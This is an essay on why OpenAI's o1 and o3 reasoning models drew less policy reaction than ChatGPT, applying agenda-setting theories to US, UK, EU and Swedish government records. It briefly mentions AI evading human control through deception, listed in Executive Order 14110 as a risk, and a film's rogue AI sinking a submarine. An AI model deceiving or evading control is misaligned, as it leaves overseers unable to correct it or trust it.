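# Why OpenAI's o1 and o3 drew little policy reaction compared with ChatGPT

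## What is being compared, and what theories of political attention predict

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Anyone could type a request into a web page for free and get fluent prose back. In March 2023 OpenAI followed it with GPT-4, a more capable language model. Within a year of ChatGPT's launch, the US Congress had held hearings on AI, leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and Britain had hosted an international AI summit.

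OpenAI's next big step was a different kind of model. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. On 20 December it announced o3, but did not release it to the public until April 2025. Both models made large gains on hard benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. Little official action followed that was comparable to the events of 2023.

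Policymakers may have reacted less to o1 and o3 than to ChatGPT because no product launch let the public experience the advance directly, because the United States was in an election year, because people had grown used to AI news, or because the political coalition behind government policy had changed and the new one had different aims. Each explanation has a counterpart in the academic study of political attention, where researchers have spent some fifty years asking why governments take up some problems and neglect others.

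### From quick answers to worked ones

GPT-4 and the model behind the first ChatGPT start writing their answer as soon as they receive a request, one fragment of text at a time, so any working has to happen in the answer itself. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the attempts that scored well. OpenAI (2024) reported in its system card for o1, the safety report that accompanied the release, that the o1 models learned through training to refine their working, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. The company presented this as a move from fast, intuitive thinking towards slower, more deliberate reasoning.

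Ordinary users could easily miss how much the technology had changed. A user of o1 saw a short notice such as "Thought for 5 seconds", perhaps a summary of the intermediate steps, and then an answer that looked much like those of earlier models. The extra steps help on problems where a first guess is likely to fail, such as a long proof or complicated code, and most people probably seldom bring those to a chatbot.

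### What counts as a policy reaction

Policy reaction means official action that a model release prompted or sped up. It comes at several levels. Officials may discuss a release publicly, for instance by asking about it in a hearing. An existing agency may respond to it by, for example, testing the model or writing guidance. A government may found a new institution, as Britain and the United States did in 2023 with their AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. It may also adopt binding rules.

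Some of these levels are much harder to reach than others. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) observes that an issue can get a hearing in American government fairly easily, but satisfactory policy action is extraordinarily hard to obtain. Most issues never produce a law, so the lack of a law after o3 is weak evidence that nobody in government cared. If o3 barely came up even in hearings, which are easier to get, that would be much stronger evidence.

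Bills and orders can take years to prepare, so one that appears three months after a model's release may not have been caused by it. The best evidence of influence is an official document that names the release as a reason for acting. Participants' accounts can add motives that no document records, though participants may remember themselves as more foresighted than they were. Timing is the weakest evidence and is most useful for ruling out influence, since a release cannot have prompted a decision that officials had already made. A document that doesn't name o3 may still have been influenced by it, because an official who had the model in mind might have written only of "recent advances".

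In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) argues that an event's effects show up in the two years after it, though he grants that some come and go much faster and others take far longer. By that measure, ChatGPT's period ended in November 2024. The period for the o1 preview ended in September 2026, and the one for o3, counted from its announcement, ends on 20 December 2026. As of early December 2026, the later models have therefore had nearly as much time to produce effects as ChatGPT had in its two-year period. The last months of ChatGPT's period overlap with the first months after the o1 preview, so an action from the autumn of 2024 could be an effect of either.

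### Streams, windows and focusing events

Theories of political attention start from the premise that policymakers face far more problems than their attention and resources can cover, so only some problems reach the agenda (Signé, 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the best-known account of how those problems are selected. It draws on interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation policy in the United States, and describes three streams that develop largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that people think need action. The policy stream contains proposals, which often circulate for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and officeholders' willingness to act.

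Occasionally a recognised problem, an available proposal and a willing political majority coincide for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. In his account, policy entrepreneurs bring the three together. These are people who have a favoured proposal and look for a problem to attach it to. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a recent review of research in this tradition, stress that the framework is meant for situations of ambiguity, where there is more than one way to think about the same problem. AI in 2023 was surely ambiguous in this sense, since the same chatbot could count as a threat to jobs, a source of false information, a national asset or an early sign of something dangerous.

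In Kingdon's account, a policy window can open in two broad ways. An indicator such as the unemployment rate or the crime rate may change, or a focusing event, which is sudden and widely noticed, may push an issue onto the agenda. Kingdon thought that indicators usually need a push from something more vivid before people in government pay attention. This distinction fits the two cases fairly well. ChatGPT arrived as an event, while OpenAI announced o3 with a set of test scores, which are an indicator. Specialists could tell from the scores that something had changed, but the announcement came with nothing that a non-specialist could try.

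The politics stream also differed. When ChatGPT launched, the Biden administration had just over two years left in office, and during 2023 it showed it was willing to act. When OpenAI announced o3, the administration had a month left. In Kingdon's framework, either the problem stream or the politics stream could explain why there was little policy reaction in December 2024, so the framework does not show which one mattered.

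Birkland has spent much of his career narrowing the idea of a focusing event. Kingdon had used the term for three different things: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine because people already had a vague sense that expensive machines were behind it. Birkland proposes to drop symbols and personal experiences and keep only events that happen at a definite time and place and that none of the main actors planned for their own advantage. Under his earlier definition, from 1997, a potential focusing event is rare, does harm, affects a specific community of place or interest, and becomes known to elites and the general public at the same time. The theory is based on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, whose effects on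 political agendas Birkland compared in *After Disaster*.

A product launch fits poorly among those events. ChatGPT's launch was rare enough, and officials certainly learned of it at the same time as everyone else. But it had no location in the relevant sense, it did no visible harm on the day, and the community it affected was at most a loose one of people who write for a living. The greatest mismatch is that OpenAI planned it. The two senses that Birkland wants to discard suit ChatGPT better than the one he keeps. Legislators could have personal experience of the chatbot by opening it at home, and be impressed or alarmed. The product also made a vague unease about AI concrete, much as the scanner had done for medical costs.

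Other researchers have been less strict. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, cite Birkland's early work and treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, on the view that such events may be sudden or staged. They analysed 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users in 117 countries posted between the launch and 1 February 2023. People in technical occupations tended to join the discussion early and speak well of the chatbot. People whose work centred on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The overall tone grew more critical over the period, mostly because of these newcomers, while the early enthusiasts largely kept their opinions. The study does not measure what governments did, but its findings matter for politics because they show that, within weeks, the subject had spread beyond people who follow AI to people who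 thought they might lose by it.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues also ask why DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier image generator, caused so much less discussion than ChatGPT, although the public could see and use it too. They suggest that text matters to more occupations than images do, that people find it harder to tell machine-written text from human writing, and that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave ChatGPT legitimacy. If DALL-E drew only modest attention, public access alone cannot explain the attention to ChatGPT, though it may have been necessary.

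By Birkland's criteria, o3 does worse than ChatGPT on nearly every count. It was one of many announcements in a busy year, it harmed nobody, and officials and the public never discovered it at the same moment. OpenAI announced it in December but didn't release it until April. Birkland also disagrees with scholars who count scientific breakthroughs and technological changes among the events that move agendas. He argues that such changes may look sudden but tend to build up over time, which describes a series of steadily improving models quite well.

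Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know how much an event focused attention until its effects are in. It would be circular to call ChatGPT a focusing event because hearings followed, and then to explain the hearings by the focusing event. The concept is useful only if it relies on features that an observer could have checked on the day of release, such as who could use the model, how many people had a stake in what it did, and whether officials heard of it when everyone else did. In Birkland's view, even a real focusing event doesn't guarantee any outcome, though it may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend.

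### Cycles, thresholds and delayed reactions

Kingdon and Birkland explain how issues gain public attention. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs, focuses more on how they lose it. It describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists and experts may already be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. In the second, which Downs called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm," people become frightened of the problem but are confident that the country can solve it soon. In the third, they begin to see that solving it would require sacrifices, often because the problem grows out of arrangements that benefit many people. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By then, a newer issue is usually entering the second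 stage. In the fifth, attention stays low for a long time, with occasional brief revivals.

The reaction to ChatGPT in 2023 looks a lot like the second stage, with its mixture of alarm and confidence, when a summit and a set of voluntary commitments could pass for a good start on the problem. The o1 and o3 models would then belong to the third or fourth stage. AI also had, at least roughly, the three traits that Downs thought typical of issues that go through the cycle: most people were not suffering from it, the arrangements behind the risks benefited many users and some powerful companies, and the excitement could wear off. Downs's example of the last trait was the urban riots of the 1960s, which held public attention for as long as they were on television every night.

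Downs argued that people turn away from an issue not only because they are bored but also because they have understood what they would have to give up to act on it. A decline in attention to AI after 2023 could reflect either. He also observed that institutions outlive the attention that created them. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the War on Poverty that was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a central public issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of his ideas, found that organisational activity in government peaks either along with public concern or just after it. This suggests a burst of institution-building around 2023, few new bodies after that, and steady work by the existing ones. According to OpenAI, the American and British AI safety institutes, which were products of an earlier wave of attention, both evaluated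 a version of o1 before its release, a policy reaction at the level of agency work.

The cycle fits AI less well in one respect. Downs held that public perception of a crisis mostly doesn't reflect real conditions, which are usually worse before the public discovers a problem than afterwards. He was thinking of poverty and racism, which existed long before the public noticed them. AI systems, by contrast, kept getting more capable after the public discovered them. Each big advance could in principle restart the cycle, and since Downs allowed for interest to recur in the final stage, his theory is compatible with almost any later revival of interest. A later reaction larger than the first would be harder to explain.

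The fourth theory comes from Baumgartner and Jones, who first set it out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and later rebuilt it around how governments handle information. They start from the observation that officials get too much information from interest groups, agencies, think tanks and universities, and struggle to decide what to take seriously. That seems right for o1. Its safety report was public and two governments had tested the model, so a lack of available facts was probably not what held officials back.

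Jones and Baumgartner argue that because attention is so scarce, there is no fixed relation between the strength of a signal and the size of the response. They note that more Americans died on the roads in the month after 11 September 2001 than in the attacks themselves, yet hardly anyone would have moved money from homeland security to traffic safety as a result. The threshold at which governments act on a signal also varies. A signal that leads to action when few issues are competing may lead to none when the agenda is crowded. The threshold also depends on who has mobilised and which party holds power, since a party's electoral coalition makes it more sensitive to some issues than to others. The response depends, too, on how people interpret an issue. Most Americans associated nuclear power with progress in the 1950s, but by the 1960s many associated it with danger, partly because of new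 facts and partly because its opponents argued well.

The result is long periods of stability with occasional sudden changes. Governments ignore a problem while errors accumulate, and when they finally turn to it they often overreact. ChatGPT put a convenient interface on a family of models that OpenAI had described in 2020, and it prompted a lot of official activity. o1 and o3 drew little response, though the technical change was arguably larger. Jones and Baumgartner would expect this kind of mismatch between the size of a change and the reaction to it.

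They would also have expected the reverse, which is the theory's weakness here. It is consistent with both neglect and overreaction, and it firmly rules out only a government that responds in proportion. Jones and Baumgartner test it on large collections of hearings, laws, budgets, news coverage and opinion data from the end of the Second World War to the end of the century. Two cases can illustrate the theory but hardly test it. Still, it adds the idea, missing from the other three, that a period of neglect may make a later reaction bigger.

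### Where the four explanations part company

In the last months of 2024, the new models gave the public little to notice, an election was under way or just over, AI announcements were frequent, and power was about to change hands. All four explanations predict little policy reaction under these conditions, so o1 and o3 alone cannot show which is right. The explanations differ only in what they predict for the period that followed.

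The first explanation is that o1 and o3 lacked a product moment like ChatGPT's. It draws on Birkland's point about elites and the public learning of something at the same time, and on the argument that ChatGPT made AI tangible. If officials act only when the public can experience an advance directly, a model that its developer withholds from the public should draw no reaction, however capable it is. None of the other explanations gives public access a role. Public access does not guarantee a reaction, as the case of DALL-E suggests, so a restricted model that drew a reaction would be stronger evidence against this explanation than a widely available product that drew none.

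The election is an example of the crowded agenda that Jones and Baumgartner describe. Candidates, journalists and officials were busy with the campaign in the autumn of 2024, and AI had low salience, meaning that it mattered little to people compared with other issues, whatever they thought about it. If the campaign was the obstacle, action should have resumed once it was over, whichever party won. OpenAI announced o3 more than six weeks after the vote, which already causes some difficulty for this explanation. A fair reply is that a presidential transition also crowds the agenda, though this gets less convincing with every month of 2025.

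Habituation means a weaker response to each new advance because many have come before. It is the boredom in Downs's fourth stage, but it doesn't depend on people realizing how much it would cost to solve the problem. If habituation is at work, each advance should draw less reaction than the one before, in every country, regardless of who governs and whether the public can use the model. A later release that drew a much stronger reaction from governments than o3 did would be hard to reconcile with habituation, unless that release differed in kind from what people had got used to.

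The last possible explanation is the governing coalition, meaning the officials, party factions, donors and interest groups whose support a government's policy depends on. Kingdon's politics stream and Jones and Baumgartner's remark about the party in power both point to this explanation. If the new coalition in Washington explains the weak reaction, the same government should also have reacted little to later AI advances, even with an anxious public and a widely used product. A change of course without a change of government would count against this explanation. Governments elsewhere that kept their old coalitions should have continued much as before, which neither habituation nor the lack of a product moment would predict.

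A looser version of this strict theory may be nearer the truth. A coalition might ignore an advance when people present it as a safety problem but respond at once when they present it as a contest with China or a threat to national security. Testing this would mean looking at the kind of action a government took as well as the amount. The looser version is also harder to refute, because almost any reaction can be made to look like something the coalition already wanted, unless its priorities are established from what its members said before the release. It can be tested on two later models: DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, and Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic introduced in 2026.

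## Government documents from 2023: the reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4

Governments did little about ChatGPT in the three months after its launch on 30 November 2022. Most of the steps people now associate with it came between the spring and the end of 2023. The table shows how many days after the launch each step came.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | 104 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
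| 22 March | 112 | Date of the open letter calling for a pause in AI training |
| 30 March | 120 | Italy's data protection authority issues an order against ChatGPT |
| 16 May | 167 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies in the US Senate |
| 14 June | 196 | The European Parliament adopts its version of the EU AI Act |
| 21 July | 233 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
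| 30 October | 334 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1 November | 336 | The AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park in Britain |
| 8 December | 373 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |

Some of this work had begun before ChatGPT existed, and only some of the documents mention the chatbot or GPT-4.

### Where ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear by name

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated eight days after GPT-4's release. It links a release to a demand for government action more directly than anything else that year, though it was not an official act. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter's signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. By early May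 it had 27,565 signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The press took up the letter about a week after its printed date, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) covered it on 29 March.

No government imposed a moratorium. The signatories also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems, watermarks on AI-generated content, and audits. These requests were closer to what officials later did, but such proposals were already circulating, so the overlap doesn't show that the letter persuaded them.

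Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT itself, ordering OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. In its view, the company had no legal basis for collecting data to train the model, told users too little and did not check their ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding notices and privacy controls. The authority acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018. Its complaint was about personal data and had little to do with how capable the model was.

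The best-known event in Washington was the hearing on 16 May before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording that sounded like him. Voice-cloning software had generated the audio from his past speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, reports that Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said they could not have held it a year earlier because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness.

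Altman told the senators that government intervention would be critical as models became more powerful, and suggested that the United States might require licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. He also agreed with Blumenthal that independent audits would be valuable. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, and perhaps an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

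Kingdon would have called all three policy entrepreneurs. Montgomery came close to describing a policy window when she argued that the time to build guardrails was while public attention was focused on AI. The law firm Pillsbury reported that several senators at the hearing, including Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency, but Congress never created one.

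In the voluntary commitments of 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release, to guard the files that contain unreleased models, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the models already on the market, and GPT-4 is the first example the document gives of an existing model. The drafters were clearly thinking about what might come after GPT-4, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 prompted the agreement.

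### Executive Order 14110 and the demonstrations to Biden

The executive order of 30 October was the most ambitious American action of the year. As Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, it used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make leading developers share safety test results with the government. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write safety standards for AI tools, and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling and watermarking. It also covered privacy, civil rights, consumers and workers. Agencies had between 90 and 365 days to carry out their tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security. Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

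The executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) does not mention ChatGPT or GPT-4 in its statement of purpose, eight principles or definitions. The closest it comes to stating a cause is its reference to the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing.

The definitions suggest that the drafters were worried about later and stronger models. They coined the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, useful in many contexts, and with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Their examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software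 flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Few ChatGPT users would have encountered any of these in the product.

Evidence of ChatGPT's part in the reaction has to come from participants and reporters. In early April 2023, an aide in the Oval Office asked ChatGPT to summarise a Supreme Court ruling in a dispute between New Jersey and Delaware and then turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Diamond described the scene for CNN in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* and wrote that President Biden was wowed. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, recalled the same session in TIME's profile *Arati Prabhakar* (2024). She said Biden went straight from the song to asking how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were, "and then we were off to the races". A White House official told ABC News, as Good Morning America reported, that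 Biden had a demonstration of ChatGPT in April and saw AI-generated images of himself and his dog and fake videos of himself. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, puts the demonstration in March, but April seems likelier because the other accounts agree on it.

These accounts differ on how much the session mattered. Booth's profile in TIME suggests that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar, who had shown Biden the chatbot. Diamond reported that by the end of the meeting Biden was reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority, which the West Wing had known for weeks. Diamond's account deserves more weight because it appeared in June 2023, four months before the order, when there was not yet a success to explain. If it is right, public interest in ChatGPT had already put AI on the White House agenda, and the demonstration made an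 existing concern more vivid.

Much of what alarmed Biden came from other products. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", and cited fake pictures, bad poetry and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien trace the order's provisions on labelling to the fake images and sounds, and to Biden's worry about older people getting scam calls in a familiar voice. They also report that Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, which Reed said gave the president more to worry about. The film is weak evidence about AI, but it needs no technical explanation, and neither do the cloned voice and the song.

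Their account also suggests that a crowded agenda need not keep AI out when a president cares about the subject. In the week he finalised the order, Biden was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the choice of a new Speaker of the House. A meeting on the order that his staff had planned for 30 minutes lasted 70. However, a busy week is much less of a distraction than an election campaign, and the order already had months of work behind it.

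### Work already under way

The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT. As Miller (2023) noted, it contained no specific enforcement actions. NIST had also begun its framework for managing AI risks before ChatGPT. Congress had asked for the framework years earlier, and NIST published drafts during 2022 before issuing it on 26 January 2023, 57 days after ChatGPT's release. The executive order cites both documents as foundations.

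The pace of the work and the attention from senior officials were new. People who had advised the White House told Diamond they had worried, before ChatGPT came out, that the White House was giving AI policy too little attention. By June 2023 senior officials were meeting on the subject two or three times a week. The compulsory reporting of safety tests was also new and went well beyond the blueprint.

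Britain changed course more visibly. On 29 March 2023 its government published a white paper that promised to avoid heavy-handed legislation. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The declaration doesn't mention any products, but a discussion paper the government prepared for the summit gave the models behind ChatGPT as an example of frontier AI. The summit produced no binding rules. Hosting it served Sunak's aim of making Britain a hub for AI safety without the legislation that his white paper had ruled out.

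The evidence from the EU is the most mixed. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, which would regulate AI according to the risks of each use. That approach fits badly with a chatbot that people can use for almost anything. Some governments had seen this problem before ChatGPT, and the joint position that member states adopted on 6 December 2022 already had provisions for general-purpose AI. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so it can't have been the reason for them. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 went further by adding duties for developers of foundation models, and the Parliament's announcement used ChatGPT as an example of the systems it would cover.

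The final text of the EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also, among other things, test them and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. ChatGPT probably made these rules stricter and more urgent, but the EU would have had an AI Act without it, and quite possibly some rules for general-purpose models.

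### Local officials in the United States before and after ChatGPT

The documents and reporting so far concern a few dozen people at the top. A survey of local officials covers a wider group, and its first wave happened to take place before ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on two random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first wave, in spring 2022, had 524 respondents (the paper gives its dates as April to May in one place and May to June in another). The second, in May and June 2023, had 504. The main questions were the same both times.

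Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. Republicans made up a slightly larger share of the second sample, so the party mix can't explain the overall rise. The narrowing of the gap is less certain. After adjusting for differences between respondents, Hatz and colleagues found a significant rise in support, but no statistically significant difference between the parties in how much it rose.

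Views on specific policies, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on robots, hardly changed, and neither did most expectations about AI's effects up to 2050. But respondents were more pessimistic in 2023 about AI's overall impact up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative, compared with 22% and 55% in 2023. The survey also used this question to measure the outcome of an experiment, which may make the two years harder to compare. The results suggest that many officials came to believe that somebody should regulate AI without changing their minds about how. Across both waves, 57% thought their own local government was unlikely to face AI decisions in the next few years, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make them.

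The survey is good evidence that opinion among officials shifted in both parties during the year of ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the shift. Each wave questioned different people, so the survey can't show which individuals changed their minds. Only one wave preceded the launch, so it also can't show whether support was already rising. Hatz and colleagues list other releases between the waves, including GPT-4, the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and they accept that they cannot rule out other influences. The second wave also came after the pause letter and during a run of congressional hearings.

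### Sweden, where academics led the debate

Politicians did not take the lead everywhere. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the debate and opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided the articles among themselves and judged whether each article's main argument included a near-term risk, a long-term risk or neither.

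The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, mostly because of pieces on near-term risks. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. In their articles, politicians never argued from a long-term risk and mostly did not argue from risk at all. The exact numbers are a little uncertain because the paper's breakdown by risk covers only 12 of the politicians' 14 articles. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite was leading the debate, in a country where parties have traditionally shaped opinion.

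The study covers one kind of text in one country. It counts authors over more than two decades, so it doesn't show how many politicians wrote after ChatGPT's release. Politicians could also discuss AI in parliament or in Brussels. Sweden's AI rules were going to come from the EU, so its national politicians had less reason to compete over the issue. Still, ChatGPT was as available in Sweden as in the United States, and politicians in the two countries seem to have responded quite differently, so the product could start a public debate without politicians leading it.

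### Warnings, companies and a willing administration

People in Washington were ready to turn public interest into proposals. Scientists had warned about advanced AI for years, and the pause letter cites books by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell that long predate ChatGPT. In 2023 they got an official audience. Blumenthal put a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute into the record of the May hearing. Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) records that his subcommittee heard from Russell and Bengio, who had both signed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 25 July. It was the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

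Diamond reported that most leading AI companies also wanted Washington to regulate them, though their proposals and motives differed. This is unusual for an industry facing regulation. A licensing system like the one Altman suggested would have bound OpenAI, but it might also have hindered smaller rivals. The July commitments were possible only because the companies were willing to work with officials.

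The administration had its own reasons to act on AI. Jeff Zients became Biden's chief of staff in February 2023, as interest in ChatGPT was growing rapidly, and one senior official called him an "accelerator" of the work on AI. Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media, a regret Blumenthal and Marcus also voiced in the Senate. Boak and O'Brien also describe considerable pressure from labour and civil rights groups, allies of the Democratic Party who wanted the policy to cover harms AI was already causing. The order's long passages on workers, discrimination and consumers suited the coalition Biden depended on.

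Legislation was slower. Durbin remarked at the May hearing that the Senate was designed to slow things down, and although the number of AI bills rose that year, no comprehensive law passed. Senior officials acknowledged to Diamond that some problems would need legislation, but they relied on executive action because it could be taken at once. This made the American reaction faster, but it also meant that most of it depended on who was president.

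## Government documents after o1 and o3

The Biden administration, which had issued the 2023 executive order on AI, was still in office when OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December. Officials were active on AI during those months and the weeks after. The table lists the main events up to the end of January 2025 and the role a reasoning model played in each.

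| Date | Event | Role of o1 or o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | Senate hearing on oversight of AI | o1 mentioned |
| 29 September | Veto of California's SB 1047 | Absent from the stated reasons |
| 24 October | National security memorandum on AI | Absent as a cause |
| 17 December | Report of the House AI task force | Absent as a cause |
| 18 December | US and UK institutes publish their test of o1 | Cause |
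| 15 January 2025 | Export rule for AI chips and models | Absent as a cause |
| 29 January | International AI Safety Report | o3 mentioned |
| 30 January | Date set for Altman's briefing of US officials | Unclear |

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

When o1 came out, California Governor Gavin Newsom had a frontier AI bill, Senate Bill 1047, before him. The legislature had passed it in late August, and he had until the end of September to decide on it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for hazardous capabilities and take steps against catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose Action Fund had co-sponsored the bill, called it the most ambitious legislation yet aimed at frontier AI in *AI Safety Newsletter #42*.

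Supporters of SB 1047 immediately cited o1 in arguing for it. OpenAI had rated the model a higher risk than its predecessors for help with biological and similar weapons, and Yoshua Bengio told the Financial Times that this made a law like SB 1047 more urgent, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also cited o1 in support of the bill. Both already supported the bill. The Office of Senator Wiener, the bill's author, had named Bengio as a supporter before o1's release, and Hendrycks's organisation had helped to sponsor it. There is no sign that the model brought the bill an important new ally.

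Newsom vetoed the bill 17 days after the release. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He mentioned neither o1 nor reasoning models, and came closest when he remarked that AI capabilities were continuing to "scale at an impressive pace".

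Newsom could have used o1 to defend his veto. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each answer. If so, a developer could improve a model considerably without a much larger initial training run, and a law that covers models based on the size of that run might miss some dangerous ones. So o1 was a reason to act quickly, but also a reason to rewrite the bill. Newsom used neither argument, which suggests that o1 had little to do with his decision. But a veto message is a public justification and may leave out some of a governor's reasons. The Center for AI Safety noted that Reid Hoffman and Ron Conway, major donors to Newsom with financial interests in AI companies, celebrated the veto.

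He remained open to regulating frontier AI. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He wanted such a law to draw on an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing, and he promised to work on it with the legislature and outside experts, a commitment that became important in 2025.

### Business already on the calendar

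In the week of o1's release, Washington was busy with AI work that had started earlier. The newsletter Transformer listed a draft Commerce Department rule that would make developers report on their safety tests, nine AI bills that the House Science Committee had just advanced, and a White House meeting with Altman and other executives about data centres. One of the bills would have given the American AI safety institute a basis in law and $10 million.

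The Senate Judiciary Committee also held a hearing on AI oversight five days after o1's release. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the company's new system was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk. This was the earliest official discussion of o1, and it happened because the hearing was already planned and a witness chose to mention the model.

The White House issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October, six weeks after o1's release. The 2023 executive order had required it, according to the memorandum's opening sentence and *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. In the week of o1's release, Transformer reported that the memorandum was already being prepared. It cited a Washington Post report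 that the motive was the growing possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Some officials were evidently worried about rapid progress before they had seen o1.

The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI attributes AI progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger training datasets. It does not mention using more computation to answer each question, which was what was new about o1. The memorandum does direct the AI Safety Institute to find ways to measure models' abilities in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning within 180 days. An official may have had o1 in mind, since these are the areas where it had improved most, but they are also the obvious areas to measure.

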